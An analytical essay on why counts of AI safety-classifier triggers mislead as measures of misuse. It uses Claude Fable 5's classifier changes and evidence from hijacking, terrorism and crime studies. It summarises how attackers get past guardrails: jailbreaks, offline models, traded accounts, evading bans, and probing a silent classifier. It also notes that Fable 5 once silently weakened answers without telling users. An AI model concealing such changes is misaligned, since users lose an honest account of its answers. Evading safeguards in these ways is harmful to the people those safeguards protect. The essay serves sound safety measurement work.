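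The number of detected attempts is in turn a lower bound on all attempts. A developer that finds 3,000 real attempts among its 7,000 triggers knows that people tried at least 3,000 times, which can refute a claim that nobody misuses the service, for example. The lower bound was 6,000 the quarter before, but a fall in the lower bound doesn't show that the total number of attempts fell. The only upper bound in the developer's records is the total number of requests, which is too large to help.

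With false triggers out of the way, the number of missed attempts follows from the number caught, C, and the detection probability:

missed attempts = C × (1 − d) / d

For the 3,000 attempts caught in the second quarter, this gives:

| If the detection probability is | Attempts reaching the classifier | Missed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,333 | 333 |
| 0.75 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
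| 0.375 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 27,000 |

The first quarter had 2,000 missed attempts, so the break-even point is 0.6. Misuse on this system has fallen if the classifier still detects more than 60 per cent of attempts, and risen if it detects less. The developer therefore doesn't need an exact figure for d to know whether misuse rose or fell, but it needs some evidence about d from outside the count.

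Border officials face the same calculation. Over roughly a decade, the US government added agents and equipment on its border with Mexico, and the number of migrants it apprehended fell sharply. According to the National Academies' *Options for Estimating Illegal Entries at the U.S.-Mexico Border*, this trend alone does not show whether the spending worked, and estimating the number of attempted crossings is also critical.

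A Cato Institute article by a member of a team that made such estimates for the Department of Homeland Security describes the method. The team first set aside asylum seekers, who cross and then present themselves to officers. Counting them as catches would make enforcement look more effective than it was, just as counting false triggers as caught attempts would for a safeguard. The team then estimated the probability of apprehension from survey data and repeat crossings, and used it to convert apprehensions into successful entries. It put the probability between official crossing points at roughly 40 per cent in 2005 and 55 per cent in 2015, which means successful entries per apprehension fell from 1.5 to about 0.8. The article attributes the modest size of the increase in probability to smuggling organisations, which it calls an "adaptive adversary".

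Estimates like these are very uncertain. According to *Reporting on Border Security Metrics Could Be Improved* (2023), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the department estimated that it apprehended 66 per cent of people crossing in the 2020 fiscal year, with a likely range of 60 to 74 per cent. That range implies that for every 100 people apprehended, between 35 and 67 got through. GAO also found that the department had not reassessed part of its model since 2016, although the number of people crossing and their countries of origin had changed.

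Outsiders have less information than the developer. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. It gave no reason for the 37 per cent fall. It does publish appeal figures, which give some evidence about false bans. It overturned about 1,500 of 36,000 appeals in the first period and 1,000 of 35,000 in the second.

The company overturned about 4 per cent of appeals in late 2024. If the same share of all bans were mistakes, there would have been about 46,000 mistaken bans, and eliminating all of them would explain only about a ninth of the fall. This is a rough argument, because people who appeal may not be typical of everyone who was banned. It suggests that most of the fall had other causes, which could include fewer violations, weaker detection or a change in the company's policy on bans.

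### Careless and skilled attackers

So far the formula has treated all attackers alike. For two groups with different skills, it becomes

N = F + A₁ × d₁ + A₂ × d₂

Suppose that the 8,000 attempts in the first quarter came from two groups. Careless users made 7,500 attempts, and the classifier caught 80 per cent of them, or 6,000. Skilled attackers made the other 500, and the classifier caught none. The overall detection probability is 6,000 / 8,000 = 0.75, as before, and the count is still 10,000.

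| | Careless attempts | Skilled attempts | Triggers | Careless successes | Skilled successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 7,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Skilled attempts double | 7,500 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Half the careless users give up and skilled attempts triple | 3,750 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 750 | 1,500 |

If the classifier catches no skilled attempts, the number of triggers stays the same whether those attempts double or stop altogether. It changes little if the classifier catches a few of them. At a detection probability of 5 per cent, the 500 skilled attempts produce 25 of roughly 10,000 triggers, and doubling the attempts adds another 25.

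The bottom row is the most worrying. The count falls by 30 per cent, mostly for the good reason that careless users have given up. But successful attempts rise from 2,000 to 2,250, and most now come from skilled attackers. If a skilled attacker's success does ten times as much harm as a careless user's, total harm rises about 2.4-fold.

Meta warns about the same effect in its own figures. For example, if spammers share 10 million posts containing one malicious link, Meta removes them all once it detects the link, and the count jumps because the spam was crude and easy to catch. The next month's count may drop dramatically even if detection has improved. More subtle violations can add very little to either month's total. Facebook (2019) also pointed out that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it, and a count of removals omits that content.

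A developer might hope to estimate how many attackers it doesn't see from the ones it does. If many accounts set off the classifier once, fewer twice and a handful three times, the developer might extrapolate to the number that never set it off. Ecologists do something similar when they trap, mark and release animals and record how often they catch each one again.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows why this is unreliable when some animals are harder to catch than others. If some have no chance of capture, researchers can only estimate the size of the catchable group. That applies to the skilled attackers in the example. The problem remains even when every animal is catchable. Link constructs two populations in which each animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of capture over six rounds of trapping. In one, the chance of capture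 per round varies evenly from about 1 to 76 per cent. The other has three types of animal, with chances of 16, 45 and 69 per cent. Both produce exactly the same expected pattern of captures, but for every 100 animals caught, about 22 go uncaught in the first population and 15 in the second.

In another of Link's examples, two standard statistical models fit almost the same data but estimated 83 and 156 uncaught animals. Link (2003) had already found, in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, that even very large samples don't let an analyst choose between reasonable models. A developer is probably worse off than an ecologist, because a banned attacker can come back with a new account, whereas a marked animal keeps its mark. Attackers also have a good reason to look like a smaller population, which animals don't try to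 do.

### Rising counts

The same formula applies when the count goes up. Suppose it rises from 10,000 to 11,200.

| What changed | False triggers (F) | Attempts (A) | Detection probability (d) | Triggers (N) | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks more harmless requests | 5,200 | 8,000 | 0.75 | 11,200 | 2,000 |
| People make more attempts | 4,000 | 9,600 | 0.75 | 11,200 | 2,400 |
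| The classifier detects more attempts | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.90 | 11,200 | 800 |

A board that treats every increase as bad news would criticise the team that cut successful misuse by 60 per cent. Even an increase in attempts can mean less successful misuse overall. If the extra 1,600 attempts came from people who moved from a system with a detection probability of 0.25, about 1,200 of those attempts would have succeeded there, compared with 400 here.

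Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) contains an example of each cause from the same three months. Removals of drug content on Facebook rose from 3.9 million to 4.1 million because Meta had improved its detection. Removals of spam rose from 734 million to 1.4 billion because of a series of spam attacks in August. Removals of terrorism content on Instagram rose from 1.9 million to 2.2 million because Meta had mistakenly added harmless videos to the database it uses to recognise banned ones. Meta found these causes by investigating each increase, and nobody could have worked them out from the totals alone.

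The size of a rise occasionally rules out an explanation. If a classifier was already catching more than half of real attempts, better detection alone could not double the number it caught.

One change to a safeguard can also affect more than one part of the formula. Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier for Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If a classifier like that also catches more real attempts, the better detection and the extra false alarms both raise its trigger count. A company can also lower its count by searching less actively for violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta's removals of hateful posts fell to their lowest since 2018 after it cut back proactive enforcement of most of its policies.

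Anthropic's bans rose again after their fall in early 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of that year, and the company's figure for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many. By January 2026, the company's stated reasons for banning accounts had expanded beyond breaches of the usage policy to include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a broader definition.

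Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. The company said it detected such material in the first half by matching uploads against known images, and in the second half by using classifiers as well. Better detection therefore probably caused much of the rise, though uploads may also have increased.

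## Could the fall come from a change in the safeguard itself?

A developer can raise or lower its trigger count overnight by changing a classifier. Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 several times in the summer of 2026 and described most of the changes in public. Fable 5 is the general-use version of a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release without safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. When one of Fable 5's classifiers triggers, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

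### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. Most questions about biology and chemistry fell back, whatever their purpose. Anthropic reported from early data that the classifiers triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions.

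The margin soon produced false positives in outside testing. In an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that handled Fable 5's fallbacks, answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample. The testers also warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

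Until 11 June, according to WinBuzzer (2026), Fable 5 could weaken or alter its answers to some suspicious requests without telling the user. Anthropic then said it would send those requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time. The count of fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would have risen even if the classifiers flagged the same requests as before.

The next day, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. A second-quarter count would therefore cover about three days of use, and a third-quarter count about three months.

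Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had announced on 30 June. Anthropic trained it in response to an outside report of a way to bypass the old one, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false triggers on coding requests.

The biology count, by contrast, fell on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define dangerous content for the classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. Far fewer questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now trigger fallbacks, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

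Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and looser cybersecurity ones. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post by Logan Kelly for a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, quotes Anthropic as promising users of its programming tool, Claude Code, "around 60% fewer interventions per session". MacRumors (2026) reports this as a 60 per cent fall in false positives. A fall in interventions is not the same as a fall in false positives, because Anthropic also began to allow some work that it used to block on purpose. Suppose 100 interventions consisted of 60 false positives, 30 deliberate blocks of work that Fable 5.1 now permits, and 10 other correct blocks. If Anthropic halved the false positives and stopped the 30 deliberate blocks, interventions would fall by 60 per cent but false positives by only 50 per cent.

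| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on the count if attackers do nothing new | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Starting level | Triggers in under 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | Hidden safeguard becomes a visible fallback | Up, for anyone counting fallbacks | None |
| 12 June | Access suspended | Down to zero | None needed |
| 1 July | Access restored with a new cybersecurity classifier | Up | No figure for harmless requests |
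| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Down | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with looser cybersecurity safeguards | Down | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

These figures are all self-reported. The count could have risen or fallen sharply several times within three months without any change in attackers' behavior. Other developers were moving in different directions. Kelly notes that in the week Fable 5.1 was released, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work.

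### Why attackers hardly affect the total

Even without such revisions, a total trigger count can be a poor measure of misuse, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier detects 90 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly triggers on 0.5 per cent of the rest:

real attempts caught = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

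false triggers = 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995

total triggers = 50,895

The classifier correctly identifies 99.5 per cent of harmless requests and 90 per cent of malicious ones, yet only 1.8 per cent of its triggers come from real attempts. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 0.5 per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber the malicious requests caught.

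If every attacker left, the count would fall by 1.8 per cent, from 50,895 to 49,995. Chance would typically move a count of this size by 200 or 300 from month to month, so an analyst might notice a drop of 900 if nothing else changed. But a 1.8 per cent dip in ordinary traffic would have the same effect, as would a fall in the false-trigger rate from 0.5 to 0.491 per cent.

Fable 5 probably had the same problem at launch. If its classifiers triggered in one session in 20, at least one session in 40 would have to involve misuse for half of those triggered sessions to be real misuse. That seems very unlikely for a product that people mostly use for programming and office work.

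The next table shows what happens to the same month's traffic after a revision that removes 85 per cent of false triggers.

| | False triggers | Attempts caught | Total triggers | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 49,995 | 900 | 50,895 | 100 |
| Original classifier, every attacker leaves | 49,995 | 0 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Revised classifier, detection stays at 90% | 7,499 | 900 | 8,399 | 100 |
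| Revised classifier, detection falls to 45% | 7,499 | 450 | 7,949 | 550 |

The revision cuts the count by 83.5 per cent if detection stays the same and by 84.4 per cent if it halves, but in the second case more than five times as many attempts get through.

A revision like this can still make later counts more useful, even though they can't be compared with those from earlier months. With detection at 90 per cent, real attempts make up nearly 11 per cent of the revised classifier's triggers, so if every attacker left, the count would fall by that much instead of by 1.8 per cent.

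### Fewer false triggers and the miss rate

A developer can reduce false triggers by raising the score at which a classifier triggers, but some real misuse attempts that used to score just high enough will then pass. The developer can also train the classifier to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately, which can reduce false triggers with no loss of detection.

Anthropic describes the August biology update mainly as the second kind. It says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve either research or a weapon, and that its staff checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. That is some reassurance, but Anthropic published no miss rate, the share of real attempts that get past the classifier. The 85 per cent figure would be the same whether the miss rate stayed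 level or rose several-fold, so it can't show on its own whether the update was safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives more detail on the September change. The new cybersecurity classifiers got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flag. Anthropic also tested the model against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per task, was told when the safeguards blocked it, and could go back and try a different approach. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 had.

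These results are good evidence that Anthropic reduced false triggers without a large loss of detection. The automated attacker is the more informative test because it reacts to being blocked. A maximum score on a fixed set of examples shows that the classifier catches the kinds of misuse Anthropic already knew about, but real attackers have a strong incentive to try other kinds. Anthropic also designed, ran and graded both tests itself.

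### Changes in policy, users and products

The count also depends on what the developer wants to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. It warned in July that the classifiers' behaviour might change with feedback and experience. It then wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for any vulnerability in source code, the code programmers write, but still blocks searches in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to need those searches.

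A request to find a subtle flaw in source code could therefore be a correct trigger in August and a false one in September. In the formula N = F + A × d, this change moves such requests from A, the attempts, to ordinary traffic. Petroleum companies met the same problem in 2021, when API and CCPS reclassified releases of acids and bases. The simplest remedy is to grade one sample of old triggers twice, once under each policy. The difference between the two sets of grades is the effect of the policy change.

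Developers also need to say which stage's triggers they are counting. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard. A probe on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. If Anthropic made the probe less sensitive, it might escalate half as much traffic while the number of blocks hardly changed.

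User numbers can change just as abruptly. After the suspension, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and charged for use after that. Many people presumably tried the model before the charge began, so a fall in triggers after 7 July could mean that fewer people were using it.

Dividing by sessions corrects for the number of users but not for what they do. For example, a developer might have a chat app in which 1 per cent of sessions set off a trigger, and a coding tool in which 6 per cent do:

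| | Chat sessions | Coding sessions | Triggers | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6 million | 4 million | 300,000 | 3% |
| Second quarter | 8 million | 2 million | 200,000 | 2% |

The overall count and the overall rate both fall by a third, although the rate in each product is unchanged. The developer can avoid this misleading fall by calculating the rate for each product separately and combining the rates with fixed weights, here 60 per cent chat and 40 per cent coding. This gives 3 per cent in both quarters. Epidemiologists use the same method with age groups when they compare death rates in two countries.

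Some subjects, like some products, produce more triggers than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93 per cent on graduate-level science questions, but 56 per cent when the testers counted its refusals as failures. The number of triggers could rise when more science students use the model before exams, and fall again when term ends.

The harmless users who set off the most triggers may also be the first to move to other versions or products. Anthropic offers vetted biologists and security professionals versions of its models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a separate product that lets business customers run security scans on Mythos 5. Each security team that moves its scans there takes harmless triggers out of Fable 5's count. A company-wide total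 could also fall if customers switched from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often.

### Joining the old series to the new one

Statistics offices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. Suppose the index stands at 120 in December, and the office switches to a new basket that costs £200 in December and £204 in January. The new basket may be much more expensive than the old one, but that difference is not inflation. The office therefore prices both baskets in December, uses the old one up to that month and the new one afterwards, and sets January's index at 120 × 204 / 200 = 122.4.

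A developer can join the counts from two versions of a classifier in much the same way:

1. Run both versions on the same requests for an overlap period, such as a month. One version acts, and the other only records what it would have done.
2. Divide the new version's count by the old version's count to get a link factor.
3. Multiply the earlier counts by the link factor, so that the whole series uses the new version's scale.
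4. Read a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagreed.
5. Keep the original counts, and mark the date of the change on every chart.

In this invented example, July is the overlap month:

| Month | Old version | New version | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 50,000 | | 10,000 |
| June | 48,000 | | 9,600 |
| July | 51,000 | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| August | | 9,180 | 9,180 |

The link factor is 10,200 / 51,000 = 0.2. Without the overlap, the chart would show an 82 per cent fall between July and August. The joined series shows a 10 per cent fall, which the safety team can try to explain.

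Step 4 gives the team some evidence about missed attempts. Suppose both versions triggered on 9,700 of July's requests, only the old one on 41,300, and only the new one on 500. Staff read 400 of the 41,300 and find four real attempts. That suggests the new version lets through about 400 attempts that the old one caught, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 100 to 1,000. Staff also read all 500 requests that only the new version flagged and find 100 real attempts. The new version is therefore probably catching fewer attempts overall. The team still can't see attempts that both versions missed.

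A single link factor can give wrong results if the mix of triggers has changed. In the earlier example with 10 million requests, the revised classifier kept all the real catches but only 15 per cent of the false triggers, for an overall factor of 0.165. Suppose an attack wave in an earlier month had raised the catches from 900 to 9,000. The old count for that month would be 58,995, which the factor converts to about 9,700. The new version would have logged about 16,500, so the joined series would hide much of the wave. The developer can avoid this by sorting a sample of triggers into real and false and calculating a separate factor for each. Separate factors for biology and cybersecurity help for the same reason. Errors also build up, so a series that passes through three links, each accurate to within 5 per cent, may be off by about 9 per cent.

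Anthropic published something close to an overlap test for Fable 5.1. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of them the safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer, which shows that the safeguards changed for defensive programmers. The test can't supply a link factor for Fable's own count, because users of the older models may have asked for different things and the sample leaves out the malicious sessions.

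Some changes, probably including the June classifier, are too urgent for a month of preparation. The overlap can then begin on the day of the switch, with the new version acting and the old one only recording its decisions. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help reduce false positives, so it could in principle run an old classifier on a month of stored requests. Because a block changes what the user does next, the stored traffic may include reworded requests that users would not have sent if the first had gone through. Counting one event per session reduces this distortion too.

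The comparison with price indices fails when the people behind the data react to the change. Attackers try to evade a classifier, whereas shoppers don't choose groceries to mislead the statistics office. During an overlap, attackers see only the old classifier's actions, so those who have learned to get past it may still trigger the new one, which runs silently. The new classifier can therefore look better in July than in September, once attackers have had time to learn how it behaves.

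## When does a falling count mean that attackers gave up or went elsewhere?

A classifier's trigger count falls when fewer people try to misuse the model, even if the classifier stays the same. Some of those who stopped may have given up (deterrence), while others may be pursuing the same aim with another system or method (displacement). The count falls either way, but overall misuse is certain to fall only if the attackers gave up. Developers rarely see what people do after they leave. Criminologists and economists have studied this question for decades, and one of their best-known cases is airport security.

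### Hijackers and metal detectors

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes counted eight attempted or successful hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and only 11 from 1973 to September 1976. The sudden fall coincided with a rule that, from 5 January 1973, required airlines to search all passengers and hand luggage electronically for weapons.

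Other things changed at about the same time. Air marshals had been flying on selected flights since late 1970. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15 per cent in 1968 to 60 per cent in 1972 and 100 per cent from 1973. Hijackers convicted between 1972 and 1974 received sentences averaging almost 30 years. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, but the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba had already dropped from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, as news spread of how Cuba treated them.

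To separate these causes, Landes fitted a statistical model to the years before 1973, relating the number of hijackings to factors including the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast how many hijackings would have happened from 1973 to 1976 without the searches and with the chance of capture at its 1972 level. The forecasts ranged from 52 to 71, which is 41 to 60 more than the 11 that took place. (His summary gives 67 instead of 60.) He credited about 55 per cent of the reduction to measures that work before take-off, chiefly the searches, and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun.

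Landes also considered whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have faded anyway. Hijackings outside the United States fell too, from 174 in the peak years to 56 afterwards. But American arrest and sentencing figures helped explain only the hijackings in the United States. He estimated that a fad half as strong in the peak years would have meant 15 to 19 per cent fewer American hijackings, while catching 80 per cent of hijackers instead of 45 per cent would have cut the number by 55 to 63 per cent. Interest in a kind of misuse can also fade by itself, so safety teams should consider that possibility when a count falls. In that case attackers haven't moved elsewhere, but the safeguard didn't cause the fall.

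One group of hijackers stopped before the searches began. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and got away. Seventeen people copied him over the following year. The authorities killed three of them and captured the other fourteen, and by the end of 1972 nobody was still trying to copy him.

Landes describes the missing hijackings as "deterred", but he counted only hijackings, so his data would not distinguish a man who gave up crime from one who kidnapped a diplomat instead.

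Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for the kidnappers. They used quarterly figures on attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988 and modelled all the types of attack together, so that a rise in one type could help predict a rise or fall in another. They then tested whether the numbers shifted after each of six policies. Three of the policies had these effects:

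| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, diplomatic incidents | Sieges with hostages, kidnappings, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies | Sieges with hostages | Assassinations, in the long run |
| The Reagan administration's "get tough" laws of 1984 and raid on Libya in 1986 | No noticeable long-term change in attacks on US interests | No noticeable long-term change |

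*For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama news item about Enders's research, reports that he found other types of attack replaced hijackings one for one. This is a strong claim from his own university's press office, but published results point in the same direction. NSF, the American agency that funds science, reports Sandler's view that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. If so, displacement reduced the number of attacks but made them more harmful on average.

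Landes's conclusion that the searches prevented dozens of hijackings is compatible with Enders and Sandler's conclusion that terrorists switched to other attacks, because the people they studied only partly overlap. Many of Landes's hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, and a siege at an embassy would not have taken them there. A terrorist group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get either by kidnapping someone. Attackers are therefore more likely to switch when another kind of attack serves their purpose nearly as well.

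The evidence on terrorism is thin, however. In its summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and that terrorists may switch to other attacks, but it notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a later project whose researchers agreed that metal detectors made hijackings less frequent but found them ineffective against other types of attack.

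### Ordinary crime moves less than people expect

Criminologists have much more data on burglary, car theft and similar crimes. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or lighting. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 let them check whether crime had moved. These allowed 574 separate checks, because an offender might switch to a different place, time, target, method or type of crime.

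Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent, crime also fell where nobody had taken new measures, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The remaining checks, nearly half, showed neither.

The 26 per cent is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of offenders who moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces, explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. The Center also says that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the original gain. For example, if new locks prevent 100 burglaries on one estate but displace 30 to the next, they have still prevented 70 overall.

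Crime can fall even in places that got no new protection. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, think this is partly because offenders don't know how far a new risk extends. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, extra protection for some houses on the Kirkholt public housing estate in England reduced burglaries across the whole estate. Burglars had probably heard that something had changed but didn't know which houses were involved.

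The same could happen on an AI service. A developer that strengthens its cybersecurity classifier might see fraud attempts fall as well, because people who heard about the change assume it covers everything. The effect would probably wear off faster than it does with burglary, because a burglar has to risk arrest to find out which houses are protected, while someone testing an AI model often risks only a blocked request.

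There are other reasons to expect more displacement in AI misuse than Guerette and Bowers found in crime. A burglar who leaves a familiar area has to learn a new one, but a person can start using a second AI service in a few minutes. Many offenders in those 102 evaluations were probably opportunists, as are many people whose requests a classifier blocks, but an organised group is closer to Enders and Sandler's terrorists.

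### How much displacement cancels the gain

Partial displacement can still increase total misuse if the other system is weaker. In the earlier example, attackers made 8,000 attempts against a classifier with a detection probability of 0.75, and 2,000 succeeded. Suppose the people behind 4,000 of those attempts leave, so that 1,000 attempts now succeed on the developer's system. Some of them move to a system with a detection probability of 0.25 and try just as often there.

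| Share of leavers who move | Successes here | Successes elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 750 | 1,750 |
| 33% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Total misuse falls only if fewer than a third of the leavers move. In general,

break-even share = (1 − d) / ((1 − d′) × h)

where d is the detection probability here, d′ is the detection probability on the other system, and h is the harm from one success there compared with one success here. The table assumes that h is 1. If the other system has no safeguards at all (d′ = 0) but is so much less capable that each success does half as much harm, the break-even share is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 per cent. If each success does a quarter as much harm, total harm doesn't rise even if every leaver moves.

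The break-even share also falls as the developer's own safeguard improves. With d at 0.9 and the original alternative, it is 0.1 / 0.75, or about 13 per cent. Attackers facing a very good classifier were mostly failing, so they have more to gain by going elsewhere. A safety team therefore needs to know how good the alternatives are as well as how many people use them.

### What cybercriminals say about AI

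The best public evidence on how well the alternatives work for criminals comes from criminals' own discussions. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark web forums. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads into topics. Two researchers then read about 3,200 threads, chosen partly at random, partly by topic and partly with a language model's help. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

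Forum users first showed great interest in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no guardrails against harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned skills or built working tools with them. Interest declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaks, which get mainstream models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Jailbreaks worked for a while, but after late 2024 users complained that they were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

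Some then moved to open-source models that they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. Hughes and colleagues describe these models as generally much less capable, slower and demanding to run. Others reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter guardrails than American models. There was also an active trade in chatbot accounts, and users asked for help getting around bans, so some were trying to stay on the services that had blocked them.

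Most cybercriminals could work without AI by using scripts and tools that other people had already written, as most of them did before chatbots existed. A criminal who returns to an old script still does harm, but no more than before. In the formula above, h is small if the script is much less useful to the criminal than the model would have been.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and delay to hold back large-scale criminal use, even though determined people can get around them. They call this a possibly counter-intuitive result for a critical paper. They are openly sceptical of the AI industry and its claims, so they had little reason to overstate how well its safeguards work.

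The researchers acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Anyone can join these forums, so the posts reveal little about closed groups or states. People who have found something that works may keep it to themselves, although the researchers argue that a market in tools or guides would usually have appeared by now. They also don't know how many people gave up and how many went elsewhere.

A decline in forum discussion can be as ambiguous as a falling trigger count. Hughes and colleagues interpret the decline in talk about Dark AI as disappointment. Discussion of using AI to write articles in bulk also declined steadily, but they think this happened because the methods worked and users no longer needed to ask about them. They could tell the two cases apart only by reading the posts.

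### After ChatGPT refused

Organised groups have the resources to use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes one refused attempt and what happened afterwards.

In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while.

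At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, largely following the draft plan. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

A log of refusals would have shown one refusal and then nothing, just as if the user had given up. OpenAI learned that the user had gone elsewhere because they came back with an editing request.

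The campaign seems to have had little effect. Its YouTube videos got single-digit views, most of the posts that investigators found on X and Pixiv got no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv got 108 views. The refusal deserves little credit for this because, according to the user, the platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In another case, OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch that ChatGPT had written. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, probably because the account that posted the first had over 600,000 followers and the account that posted the second had 827. The quality of the AI model may matter less to such campaigns than the accounts that post the material.

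The same user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can run on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. In a separate operation, which published pro-Russian articles about Africa, a user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. That user was using both models for different parts of the job, rather than switching from one to the other after a refusal. If such a user sends the riskier part to another company's model, the first company's trigger count falls while the account stays active.

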